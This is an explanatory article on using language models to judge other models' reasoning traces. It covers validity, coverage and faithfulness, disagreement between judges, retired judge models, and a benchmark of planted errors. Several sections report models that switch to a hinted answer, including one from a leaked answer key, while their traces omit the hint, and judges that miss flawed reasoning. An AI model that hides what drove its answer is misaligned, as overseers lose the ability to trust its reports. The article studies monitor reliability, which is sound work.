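# Using language models to judge reasoning: dependence on the judge model and the limits of pass-or-fail verdicts

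## How does one language model grade another's reasoning?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People who build or compare these models may want to know whether the steps are sound, but reading thousands of traces by hand is slow and expensive. A common solution, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", is to have a second language model grade the traces. The second model is the judge, the model that wrote the trace is the evaluated model, and the judge's output is its verdict.

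### From one trace to a published rate

Suppose a question asks what fraction of a 64-litre tank is full when it contains 16 litres of water. The evaluated model writes three steps:

1. The tank contains 16 of a possible 64 litres, so the fraction is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
3. The tank is one quarter full.

The answer is correct, but step 2 is invalid because digits are not factors. Cancelling the sixes in 26/63 the same way gives 2/3, when the true value is about 0.41. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the cancelled sixes in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate what they call numerical coincidence, in which an unsound method happens to produce the correct number.

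To grade this trace, a researcher gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the trace, and instructions on what to look for and how to format the reply. Some researchers add a reference solution or a rubric, which describes what each grade requires. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) write the basic procedure as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the item under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt, and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic setting, the judge receives only x and C. It cannot run code or look anything up, although newer "agentic" judges can. The instructions can be simple. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the reasoning behind a correct answer contained any flaw, such as a logical or arithmetic error. A competent judge should return "flawed" for the tank trace, perhaps with a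 sentence about step 2.

The researcher then repeats this for every trace in the test set, records 1 for each "sound" and 0 for each "flawed", and publishes the average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) writes this average as p̂ = (1/n) Σ ẑᵢ, where ẑᵢ is the judge's verdict on item i and n is the number of items. If the judge calls 150 of 200 traces "sound", the published rate is 75%. That is the rate at which one judge, under one set of instructions, returned "sound". It matches the share of traces that really are sound only if the judge makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out.

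### Why a correct answer is not enough

On most mathematics benchmarks, a short program checks the final answer against an answer key, so no judge is needed for that step. The program uses little compute and gives the same result every time. The final answer in the tank trace passes this check.

Ye and colleagues reproduce a longer trace in which the model also reaches the correct answer through unsupported deductions. The problem concerns four coins with nominal weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit, and asks for the minimum number of weighings needed to identify the counterfeit, which is two. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so nothing the model deduces from the tilt has any support.

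Ye and colleagues express a model's expected score on final answers as about α + ε(1 − α), where α is the probability that the model reasons validly and ε is the small probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the correct answer. The formula assumes that valid reasoning always succeeds. If α = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, for example, the model scores 76%, and roughly one in thirteen of its correct answers rests on invalid reasoning. Training that rewards only the final answer can raise the score through lucky guesses without raising α.

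How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning depends heavily on the model and the problems. In about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. Claude was the judge, so the figure includes any errors Claude made, and Ye and colleagues call such audits approximate. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

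Mang and colleagues had human annotators sort such cases by type, drawing them from a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on answer correctness. In the largest group, with 34 cases, the model performed an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another 21 were "Miracle Steps", in which the correct result appears abruptly after reasoning that does not lead to it. Stronger models made the same kinds of error on a challenge set of 32 questions, where 4 of 29 cases were unsound for GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Mang and colleagues chose questions on which every correct answer from their small model had rested on unsound reasoning, so these are not general rates.

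When a model's final answer is right, whether a bad intermediate step matters depends on how the reasoning trace is used. It doesn't affect a user who wants only the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give debugging, teaching and agents that use tools as cases where one such step can do damage.

### Validity, coverage and faithfulness

"Good reasoning" can mean several things, and a judge's instructions have to specify which.

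Reasoning is valid if each step follows from what comes before it. Step 2 of the tank trace fails this test. Nwadike and colleagues also require the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier found that to test validity in factual tasks, researchers usually ask whether earlier steps entail the new one (or at least do not contradict it), and in mathematics they ask whether the calculation is correct.

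Coverage is whether a trace includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Suppose the whole trace is "The tank contains 16 of 64 litres, so it is one quarter full." This contains no false statement, but it leaves out the division. Whether that counts as a gap depends on the reader. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a person with the user's level of expertise could reach the same output without adding any non-trivial step. The division would be a non-trivial step for a child learning fractions, but not for most adults. Under their definition, a trace can get full marks for coverage even if other parts of it contradict the answer, so coverage does not imply validity.

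Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A trace that divides 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4 is valid and complete, but it would be unfaithful if the model had recalled "one quarter" from its training data and the division had played no part. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 could be a faithful record of a bad method. Recall of this kind is a real possibility. When Mang and colleagues forced their model to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark.

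Reading a model's reasoning cannot establish whether it is faithful, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. For example, one could replace 1/4 with 1/3 in step 2 and let the model continue. If it still concludes that the tank is a quarter full, the written step probably did not produce the answer, although the model may also have corrected the error.

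Published papers don't use these terms consistently. In *C2-Faith*, a benchmark for judges, Mittal and Arike (2026) use "causality" to mean validity and treat causality and coverage as the two components of "faithfulness". In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), the judge is prompted to grade faithfulness alongside utility, coherence and factuality. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, "faithfulness" most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which a judge can assess from the text. A high score in that sense is not evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

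### The forms and levels of a verdict

Researchers ask judges for four main kinds of output. For the tank trace they would look like this:

| Form of verdict | Reasonable output for the tank trace |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Flawed" |
| Graded score | 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Preference between two traces | The other trace, if it divides both numbers by 16 |
| Location of the first error | Step 2 |

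Graded scores usually come with a rubric. Emmons and colleagues score coverage by assigning 0 to a trace with none of the necessary steps, 2 to one that lacks several important steps and 4 to one that contains all the reasoning needed. They convert these ordinal grades to a percentage, such as the 99.38% they report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by dividing them by four and averaging. Mittal and Arike have the judge locate the inconsistent step by returning its position, or −1 if it finds none.

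Pairwise preferences don't require an absolute standard, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing 10 models takes 45 pairings, and comparing 100 takes 4,950.

A judge model can give a verdict on a single step or on a whole trace. To judge a step, it receives the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, and decides whether that step holds. To judge a trace, it receives everything at once. Judging steps first requires deciding where each one begins and ends. Ye and colleagues split traces at line breaks, while others split them at sentences or have a model do it. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that simple rules can produce steps of very uneven size.

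A judge can have a low error rate on individual steps but a much higher one on whole traces. Suppose a researcher calls a trace flawed whenever the judge objects to any step, and the judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently each time. A sound trace of 13 steps then has a 23% chance of being called flawed (1 − 0.98¹³).

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge can pass a flawed trace or flag a sound one. Measuring how often it does each requires traces whose status is already known, either because people have labelled them or because the researchers planted the errors themselves. Here is an invented example with 100 traces, 20 of them flawed:

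| | Judge returns "flawed" | Judge returns "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed traces | 15 | 5 |
| 80 sound traces | 8 | 72 |

The detection rate is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags, here 15/20 or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound traces that it flags, here 8/80 or 10%. Counting the flags would put the share of flawed traces at 23%, close to the true 20%, even though more than a third of the flagged traces were sound and the judge missed a quarter of the flawed ones.

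Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because both would be 100% for a judge that always returned "flawed".

Many papers report sensitivity and specificity instead. Sensitivity is the share of "positive" items that a test identifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for "negative" items. Papers differ in which class they call positive. Mittal and Arike count a flawed item as positive because they are testing whether judges catch errors, which gives the judge in the table a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. Lee and colleagues count a correct response as positive because they want to estimate accuracy, which gives the same judge a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. So when "sound" is the positive class, the detection rate equals specificity and the false alarm rate equals one minus sensitivity. A reader who overlooks this difference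 will mistake a judge that rarely rejects sound work for one that rarely misses flawed work.

### Where the practice came from and what it is for

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its present name and form. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions for chat assistants. Such questions have no answer key, and older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, worked poorly on them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare or score the answers and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They named two advantages that largely explain why the practice spread. It scales without more human labour, and the judge gives an explanation with its score.

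That agreement was about which chat answer people preferred, not whether judges can find errors in reasoning. In the same paper, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials built from 10 mathematics questions when given the default prompt. It did so in 6 trials when the prompt made it reason first, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. It also misgraded an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. These results come from a 2023 model and a tiny sample.

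Besides scoring benchmarks, judges now filter synthetic training data and supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score (You et al.). Mang et al. built a reward model that grades each whole reasoning trace against a rubric written for the specific problem. They tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, and measured the share of problems on which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly reasoned. That share was 26.7% with answer-only rewards and 62.6% with the rubric-based rewards.

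Ye and colleagues filtered training data with a process reward model (a network trained to score individual steps) instead of a prompted judge. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding a random half would have removed about 50%, so the scores helped modestly.

When reasoning can be checked mechanically, such as by recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, Nwadike and colleagues recommend doing that instead of using a judge model. They treat rubric-based judging as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. Much reasoning in ordinary language can't be checked mechanically, so researchers have to rely on a judge and face two problems.

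The result depends on the judge model. Another model, or the same model under different instructions, may have a different detection rate and false alarm rate, so the published figure can change even when the evaluated model stays the same. If the developer withdraws the judge model, nobody can repeat the measurement.

The other is that a pass-or-fail verdict discards most of what the judge might have reported. The tank trace and a trace that divides by x without checking for zero both receive the label "flawed". The label does not record which error was worse, where each occurred, or how close the judge came to the opposite verdict.

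## How much does the result change when the judge changes?

A simple test is to give several judges the same traces and compare the rates they produce. Young (2026) did this for faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, using traces from 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to download and run.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

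A companion paper, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), describes how Young collected the traces. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model then answered each question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The comparison covers five kinds of hint:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
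- Consistency: the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags in the prompt give B as the answer key.
- Grader: the automated grading system expects B.
- Unethical: someone got into the answer key without permission and found B.

In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young took the switch as evidence that the hint had influenced the model. Under Young's working definition, a trace from one of these cases is faithful if the model acknowledges in it that the hint was a factor in the answer.

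Young then applied three classifiers to all 10,276 traces. The first was a word search using 38 regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "professor" followed by "said" or "believes", and it classed 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second, the combined classifier, ran the same search, then sent every trace without a match to three language models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash) and took their majority vote. It classed 82.6% as faithful. For the third, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace without any word search and classed 69.7% as faithful.

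Young's 95% confidence intervals are 81.9% to 83.3% for the combined classifier and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet. These intervals account only for the limited number of traces, not for the choice of classifier. A researcher who had used only one classifier would have reported an uncertainty of about one percentage point, with no sign that another classifier would change the result by 12.9 points.

### Models change places

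The choice of classifier affected some models far more than others:

| Evaluated model | Word search | Combined | Sonnet 4 | Rank, combined | Rank, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 5 | 2 |
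| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% | 6 | 6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% | 7 | 10 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% | 8 | 8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 10 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% | 11 | 11 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 |

The gap between the combined classifier and Sonnet ranges from 2.6 points for Seed-1.6-Flash to 30.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B drops from first place to seventh, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third, so a developer choosing the model with the most transparent reasoning would pick a different one depending on the classifier. If every model had shifted by the same amount, the rates would still be hard to interpret, but the ranking would stay the same.

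The two rankings still partly agree. Their Spearman correlation is 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90. Young writes in *Lie to Me* that relative rankings "remain stable across both classifiers", which is hard to reconcile with two models each moving six places.

Much of the drop for Qwen3.5-27B probably comes from one kind of hint, sycophancy. Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of the model's sycophancy traces, the lowest rate among the 12 models, but 96.4% of its grader traces.

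### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Across all models, the size of the disagreement depends heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Traces | Combined: faithful | Sonnet 4: faithful | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
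| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

The share of identical verdicts, or raw agreement, can be misleading. Two classifiers that each return "faithful" for 95% of traces at random will agree about 90% of the time without responding to anything in the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each classifier returns each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

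The sycophancy traces split as follows:

| | Sonnet 4: faithful | Sonnet 4: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Combined: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Combined: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The verdicts match on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, so pₒ is 0.565. The combined classifier returned "faithful" for 97.3% of the traces and Sonnet for 53.9%. By chance, both would return "faithful" for 0.973 × 0.539 of the traces and "unfaithful" for 0.027 × 0.461, which makes pₑ about 0.537. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, which means the verdicts match only slightly more often than they would by chance.

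The low kappa seems to reflect a difference in strictness rather than classifiers responding to unrelated features of the text. Sonnet rejected 54 of the 56 traces that the combined classifier rejected, and 883 others. Because the combined classifier rejected so few traces, the highest possible kappa at these rejection rates was about 0.064.

Grader hints show the opposite problem, in which similar totals hide disagreement. The two rates differ by 2.9 points, but the verdicts differ on 543 of the 2,829 traces, or 19%. The combined classifier alone accepted 313 of these and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so most of the disagreement cancels out in the average. This is harmless if a researcher needs only the average, but it matters a good deal if the verdicts decide which traces go into a training set or to a human reviewer.

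### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes the gap to different definitions. A word search counts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was told to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model's answer depended on it.

In one of Young's examples, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and that it also arrives at B. The word search finds the mention of the professor and labels the trace "faithful". Sonnet counts the analysis as independent reasoning and labels it "unfaithful". The two methods disagree in the same way on consistency hints when a model mentions its earlier answer and then appears to work the problem out again.

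Young considers both readings defensible, and the appropriate one depends on the purpose. For every trace in the set, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the professor's opinion probably changed the conclusion in the chemistry trace. That trace mentions the professor but presents the conclusion as independent. A mention is enough if the purpose is only to alert readers to the hint, but checking whether the trace discloses the hint's effect requires the stricter definition.

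Metadata hints are the only category where Sonnet credited more traces with mentioning the hint than the word search did. Young describes a trace that says an answer fits the "expected format". The word search has no pattern for this phrase, but Sonnet counted it as an indirect reference to the answer key in the prompt.

### Separating the judge from the rest of the setup

The classifiers differed in more than their definition of faithfulness, and details in *Lie to Me* complicate Young's explanation. Young gave the panel and Sonnet the same load-bearing prompt, so the distinction between mention and dependence separates the word search from the language models, but not the panel from Sonnet.

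The panel also had very little to do with the sycophancy result. A trace that matched the word search counted as faithful without ever reaching the panel. According to Young's breakdown by hint type, the word search alone accepted 96.8% of sycophancy traces, and the panel raised this to 97.3%. The 43-point gap is thus almost entirely between a word search and a judge model. (The breakdown needs some caution. Its word-search rates imply about 82% overall, which conflicts with the 74.4% that Young reports.)

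Under the same prompt, Sonnet accepted 722 (40%) of the 1,791 traces that the panel rejected. That is a lot of disagreement, but the judges did not receive the same text. Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters for the panel, while Sonnet received up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end.

This could matter for long traces. The median trace from OLMo-3.1-32B was 3,290 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). At roughly four characters per token, that is about 13,000 characters, so the panel would have seen less than a third of it. If the model acknowledged the hint near the end, Sonnet could have found it when the panel could not. This may be why OLMo-3.1-32B did better under Sonnet, although Young did not test this explanation.

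The part of the output a classifier reads can matter even more than how much it reads. Young ran a simple keyword search separately on the models' reasoning and on the final answers shown to the user. On average, it found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a researcher who graded only the final answers would conclude that this model never acknowledged a hint.

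The study is good evidence that a faithfulness rate depends on the whole measurement method, including the judge model, the prompt, the text supplied and any word search that runs first. It does not isolate the effect of the judge model, which would require keeping the prompt and text fixed and changing only the judge.

Young also had no human labels for the traces, so we can't tell which of the three rates, if any, is correct. Even if the classifiers had agreed, they could all have made the same mistake. Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, together with the full prompts. A range is more informative than a single figure, but this one covers only the classifiers Young tried, and the true rate could lie outside it.

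### The 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of the danger of comparing rates across papers. Young reports that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the model acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's own figures are 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the combined classifier.

It would be easy to present the whole spread from 39% to 94.8% as an effect of the judge, but only the 20 points between Young's two figures come from the same traces. The difference of about 36 points between Chen and colleagues' figure and Young's Sonnet figure has several possible causes:

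- Young's hints were more explicit. The sycophancy hint gave the professor's credentials and added that the question had a well-established answer, and the unethical hint told the model to use the stolen information. Models may be more likely to mention hints like these.
- Young tested R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released after Chen and colleagues' paper had appeared.
- Both studies used a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge, but with different prompts. Young describes the criterion in *Lie to Me* as the broader of the two.
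- Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, and Young's figure covers five. Young left out a hint that worked by reordering the answer options, because it added no text for a trace to refer to.

The rate also depends on how it is averaged. The 74.8% figure pools all of DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the hints that changed its answer most often carry the most weight. Weighting the five hints equally lowers the rate to 66.6% without changing any verdict.

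Young says the 39% and the newer figures measure different constructs. That may explain part of the gap, but the studies also used different hints and different versions of the model, which could produce a gap even if both had defined faithfulness the same way. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the 36-point difference.

### When a developer retires the judge

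Even a researcher who keeps the prompt and the text constant may lose access to the judge. Young used the version of Claude Sonnet 4 dated May 14, 2025. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation software company Make warned customers that all requests to Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service would fail after that date. The date was about three months after Young's paper appeared.

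Notice periods can be short. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI is also retiring several versions of GPT-4, the judge that Zheng and colleagues used to establish the method in 2023. Its *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for these versions, which include gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo.

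Both companies suggest a newer model as a replacement. Switching to it keeps software running, but the new judge's rates may not be comparable with the old one's. If a researcher scores last year's model with Sonnet 4 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, any difference between the scores could come from the change of judge.

The judge can also change without a retirement notice. OpenAI lists "gpt-4" as another name for gpt-4-0613, and a model's developer can later point such a general name to a newer version. If a paper gives only the general name, readers may not be able to tell which model produced the verdicts, so the dated version belongs in the methods section.

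Saved data makes the loss less serious. Young published the traces and the verdicts from all three classifiers, so anyone can recalculate the rates without Sonnet 4. Another researcher could also run a newer judge on the same 10,276 traces and measure how much its verdicts differ from the stored ones. Judging the whole set with Sonnet 4 cost Young $48.99, so cost need not be a serious obstacle. But nobody can recover the verdict Sonnet 4 would have given on a trace written after the model's retirement.

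### When the evaluated models improve

A judge that never changes can still become less accurate, because the models it grades keep improving. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for fine-tuned judges, which are models trained further on examples of the task. Developers often prefer these to prompting a large commercial model because they can be smaller and cheaper to run.

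Singh and colleagues gave each judge a question and two responses from the same model, one with the correct final answer and one with an incorrect answer, and asked which was better. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct response both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Most of the results are for DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems.

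The responses came from two groups of models. The weaker group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems. The stronger and mostly newer group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, on responses from one group or the other. They used three training methods: imitating good judgements written by GPT-4o, learning to prefer good judgements over bad ones, and both together. The test questions did not appear in training, and both groups answered the same questions.

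For Mistral-24B with both forms of training, the scores were:

| Training | Weaker responses | Stronger responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| On weaker responses | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| On stronger responses | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on weaker responses lost 6.2 points when it evaluated stronger ones. This was the largest drop among the nine combinations of judge and recipe, all of which lost at least 0.9 points.

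Much of the drop seems to occur because the stronger models' responses are harder to judge, rather than because the training data is outdated. In Singh and colleagues' raw results, the untrained judges also scored lower on the stronger responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6.

A better test of outdated training is to compare judges trained on weaker responses with judges trained on stronger ones, using the same stronger responses for both. The judges trained on stronger responses were more accurate in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by about 4 on average, so training data does become outdated. Retraining loses little accuracy on older models, since these judges were only about one point worse on average on the weaker responses.

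Training the old judge a little more on new responses takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues conclude that it also achieves most of the benefit, but their raw accuracies do not support this. On stronger responses, the extra training improved the old judges' accuracy by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining from scratch with the same recipe improved it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points.

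New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Singh and colleagues tested the judge on fresh responses to both questions from its training data and questions it had not been trained on. Accuracy was lower on the new questions in all but one case, by as much as 10.2 points.

The effect depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across 14 subjects, the drop from weaker to stronger responses was at most 1.8 points. The experiment mainly compares strength, and release date tracks strength only roughly because the two groups overlap in age. Ministral-8B, in the weaker group, came out in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5-7B, in the stronger one. The final answer determined which response was correct, so the scores do not measure whether a judge can recognise sound reasoning, which other experiments test.

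The direction of the effect is still a concern for anyone tracking progress with a fixed judge. Suppose that 30% of traces are flawed for both an older and a newer model, and that the judge never flags a sound one. If the judge detects 80% of the older model's flawed traces but only 60% of the newer model's, the reported share of flawed traces falls from 24% to 18%. The newer model appears to reason better, but only because the judge misses more of its flawed traces.

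### Judges that researchers can keep

An open-weight judge remains usable after its developer retires it, because researchers can store the parameters and run the same model years later. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose Qwen-3-32B as the judge for *MM-THEBench* partly for this reason. The benchmark contains 1,340 questions about images and videos, and the judge compares each model's reasoning with reference steps that human annotators have checked. Qwen-3-32B runs on an ordinary laboratory's computers, so other groups can repeat the evaluation without depending on a company's service.

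This works only if the researcher has the model's weights. Snowflake, a data-services company, included OpenAI's open-weight 120B and 20B models alongside Claude Opus 4 in its notice *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Snowflake customers who had used the open-weight models as judges could move to another host or run the weights themselves, which is impossible with a closed model. Young describes the three-model panel as running locally, but the model names in *Lie to Me* carry a "cloud" tag, which suggests that it ran on someone else's servers. One of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, is not an open-weight model.

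A model can return different outputs on different hosts, even with the same weights. Young notes that providers of the evaluated models may compress the parameters or add their own system prompts. The same can happen with a judge, so a repeatable evaluation needs a record of the weights, the software, the settings and the exact text supplied.

A fixed judge also repeats its errors. If Qwen-3-32B consistently misses some kind of mistake, everyone who reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score, and the close match between laboratories may look like confirmation. Huang and colleagues checked for this by having human experts re-judge 300 randomly chosen instances. The judge's overall accuracy figure for final answers came within 1% of the humans'. They describe the deviations on individual steps and rubric items as small and consistent.

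This check goes further than Young was able to, but it compares only overall rates. On the grader hints, two classifiers produced nearly the same rate while disagreeing on a fifth of the traces. The check also covers only the models that Huang and colleagues tested. A stronger model may make mistakes that are harder for Qwen-3-32B to find, so the human check would need to be repeated as new models arrive.

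An open-weight judge is a good choice for keeping a series of results comparable, as long as researchers don't assume that repeatable verdicts are accurate. When they need a better judge, they can run the old and new ones on the same traces before switching. With a commercial judge, they have to do this before the provider retires the old model.

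## Can judges find the errors in a chain of reasoning?

Young had no labelled traces and so could not say which classifier was right. Tests of a judge's accuracy therefore use reasoning with known errors. Researchers can plant an error so that they know exactly where it is, but it may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Experts can instead mark the faulty steps in models' own solutions, which gives realistic errors but takes a lot of skilled work.

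### Planted errors

Mittal and Arike built their benchmark, *C2-Faith*, by planting errors in solutions from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the solution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was wrong. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step had a +1, with a median length of 13 steps.

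They then picked one step between 30% and 90% of the way through each solution and had a language model rewrite it so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. The model could flip a comparison, swap two quantities, add an unwarranted assumption or apply the wrong rule, but the new step had to look plausible. In one example, "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't follow from the steps before it. They left the later steps unchanged.

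The judges were GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. OpenAI released the first two in April 2025, so they are well behind today's strongest models. In the first task, the judge read a solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and named the first step that did not follow, if it found one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

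| Judge | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: detected | Whole chain: exact step | Whole chain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When judging single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but also rejected almost three in ten correct steps. Its detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 65 points, compared with 71 for GPT-4.1 and 82 for o4-mini. A test using only altered steps would therefore have favored DeepSeek-V3.1, even though it was the worst at telling good steps from bad ones.

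The errors o4-mini missed tended to be in words rather than symbols. It caught 93% to 95% of the rewrites that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of the 37 that restructured the sentence while keeping its topic. The steps it wrongly accepted often contained procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". Judges may therefore do worse on reasoning in ordinary language, but *C2-Faith* contains only mathematics, so its results cannot confirm this.

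### Detecting an error and locating it

On whole chains, each judge reported an error in most of the flawed solutions but named the right step much less often, by 26 to 33 points. The detection figures overstate how often judges found the real error, because naming any step counted as a detection. In roughly a fifth to a quarter of these detections, the judge named a step three or more away from the altered one, so it had probably objected to something else.

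The false alarms would badly distort a published rate of flawed traces. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are flawed and o4-mini, the best of the three judges, reads them whole. At these error rates, it would flag about 19 of the flawed traces and 32 of the 80 sound ones. A researcher would report that 51% are flawed, and most of the flagged traces would be sound.

The prompts may have caused some of these false alarms. The prompts Mittal and Arike published for the two tasks have a placeholder for the steps but not for the question. Without the question, a correct step that uses a number from it could look unsupported, and the first step has no earlier steps to follow from. This might also help explain why all three judges tended to place the error too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suggest instead that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. Neither explanation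 has been tested.

With natural errors, a judge can also flag a step that comes after the mistake. Suppose a solution assumes in step 2 that two events can't both happen, then adds their probabilities in step 6 and gets 1.3. A judge that checks the steps in order may accept step 2, which looks harmless, and reject step 6, because a probability can't exceed 1. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this as a gap between where an error is exposed and where it began. *C2-Faith* mostly avoids the problem because the steps after the altered one don't build on it.

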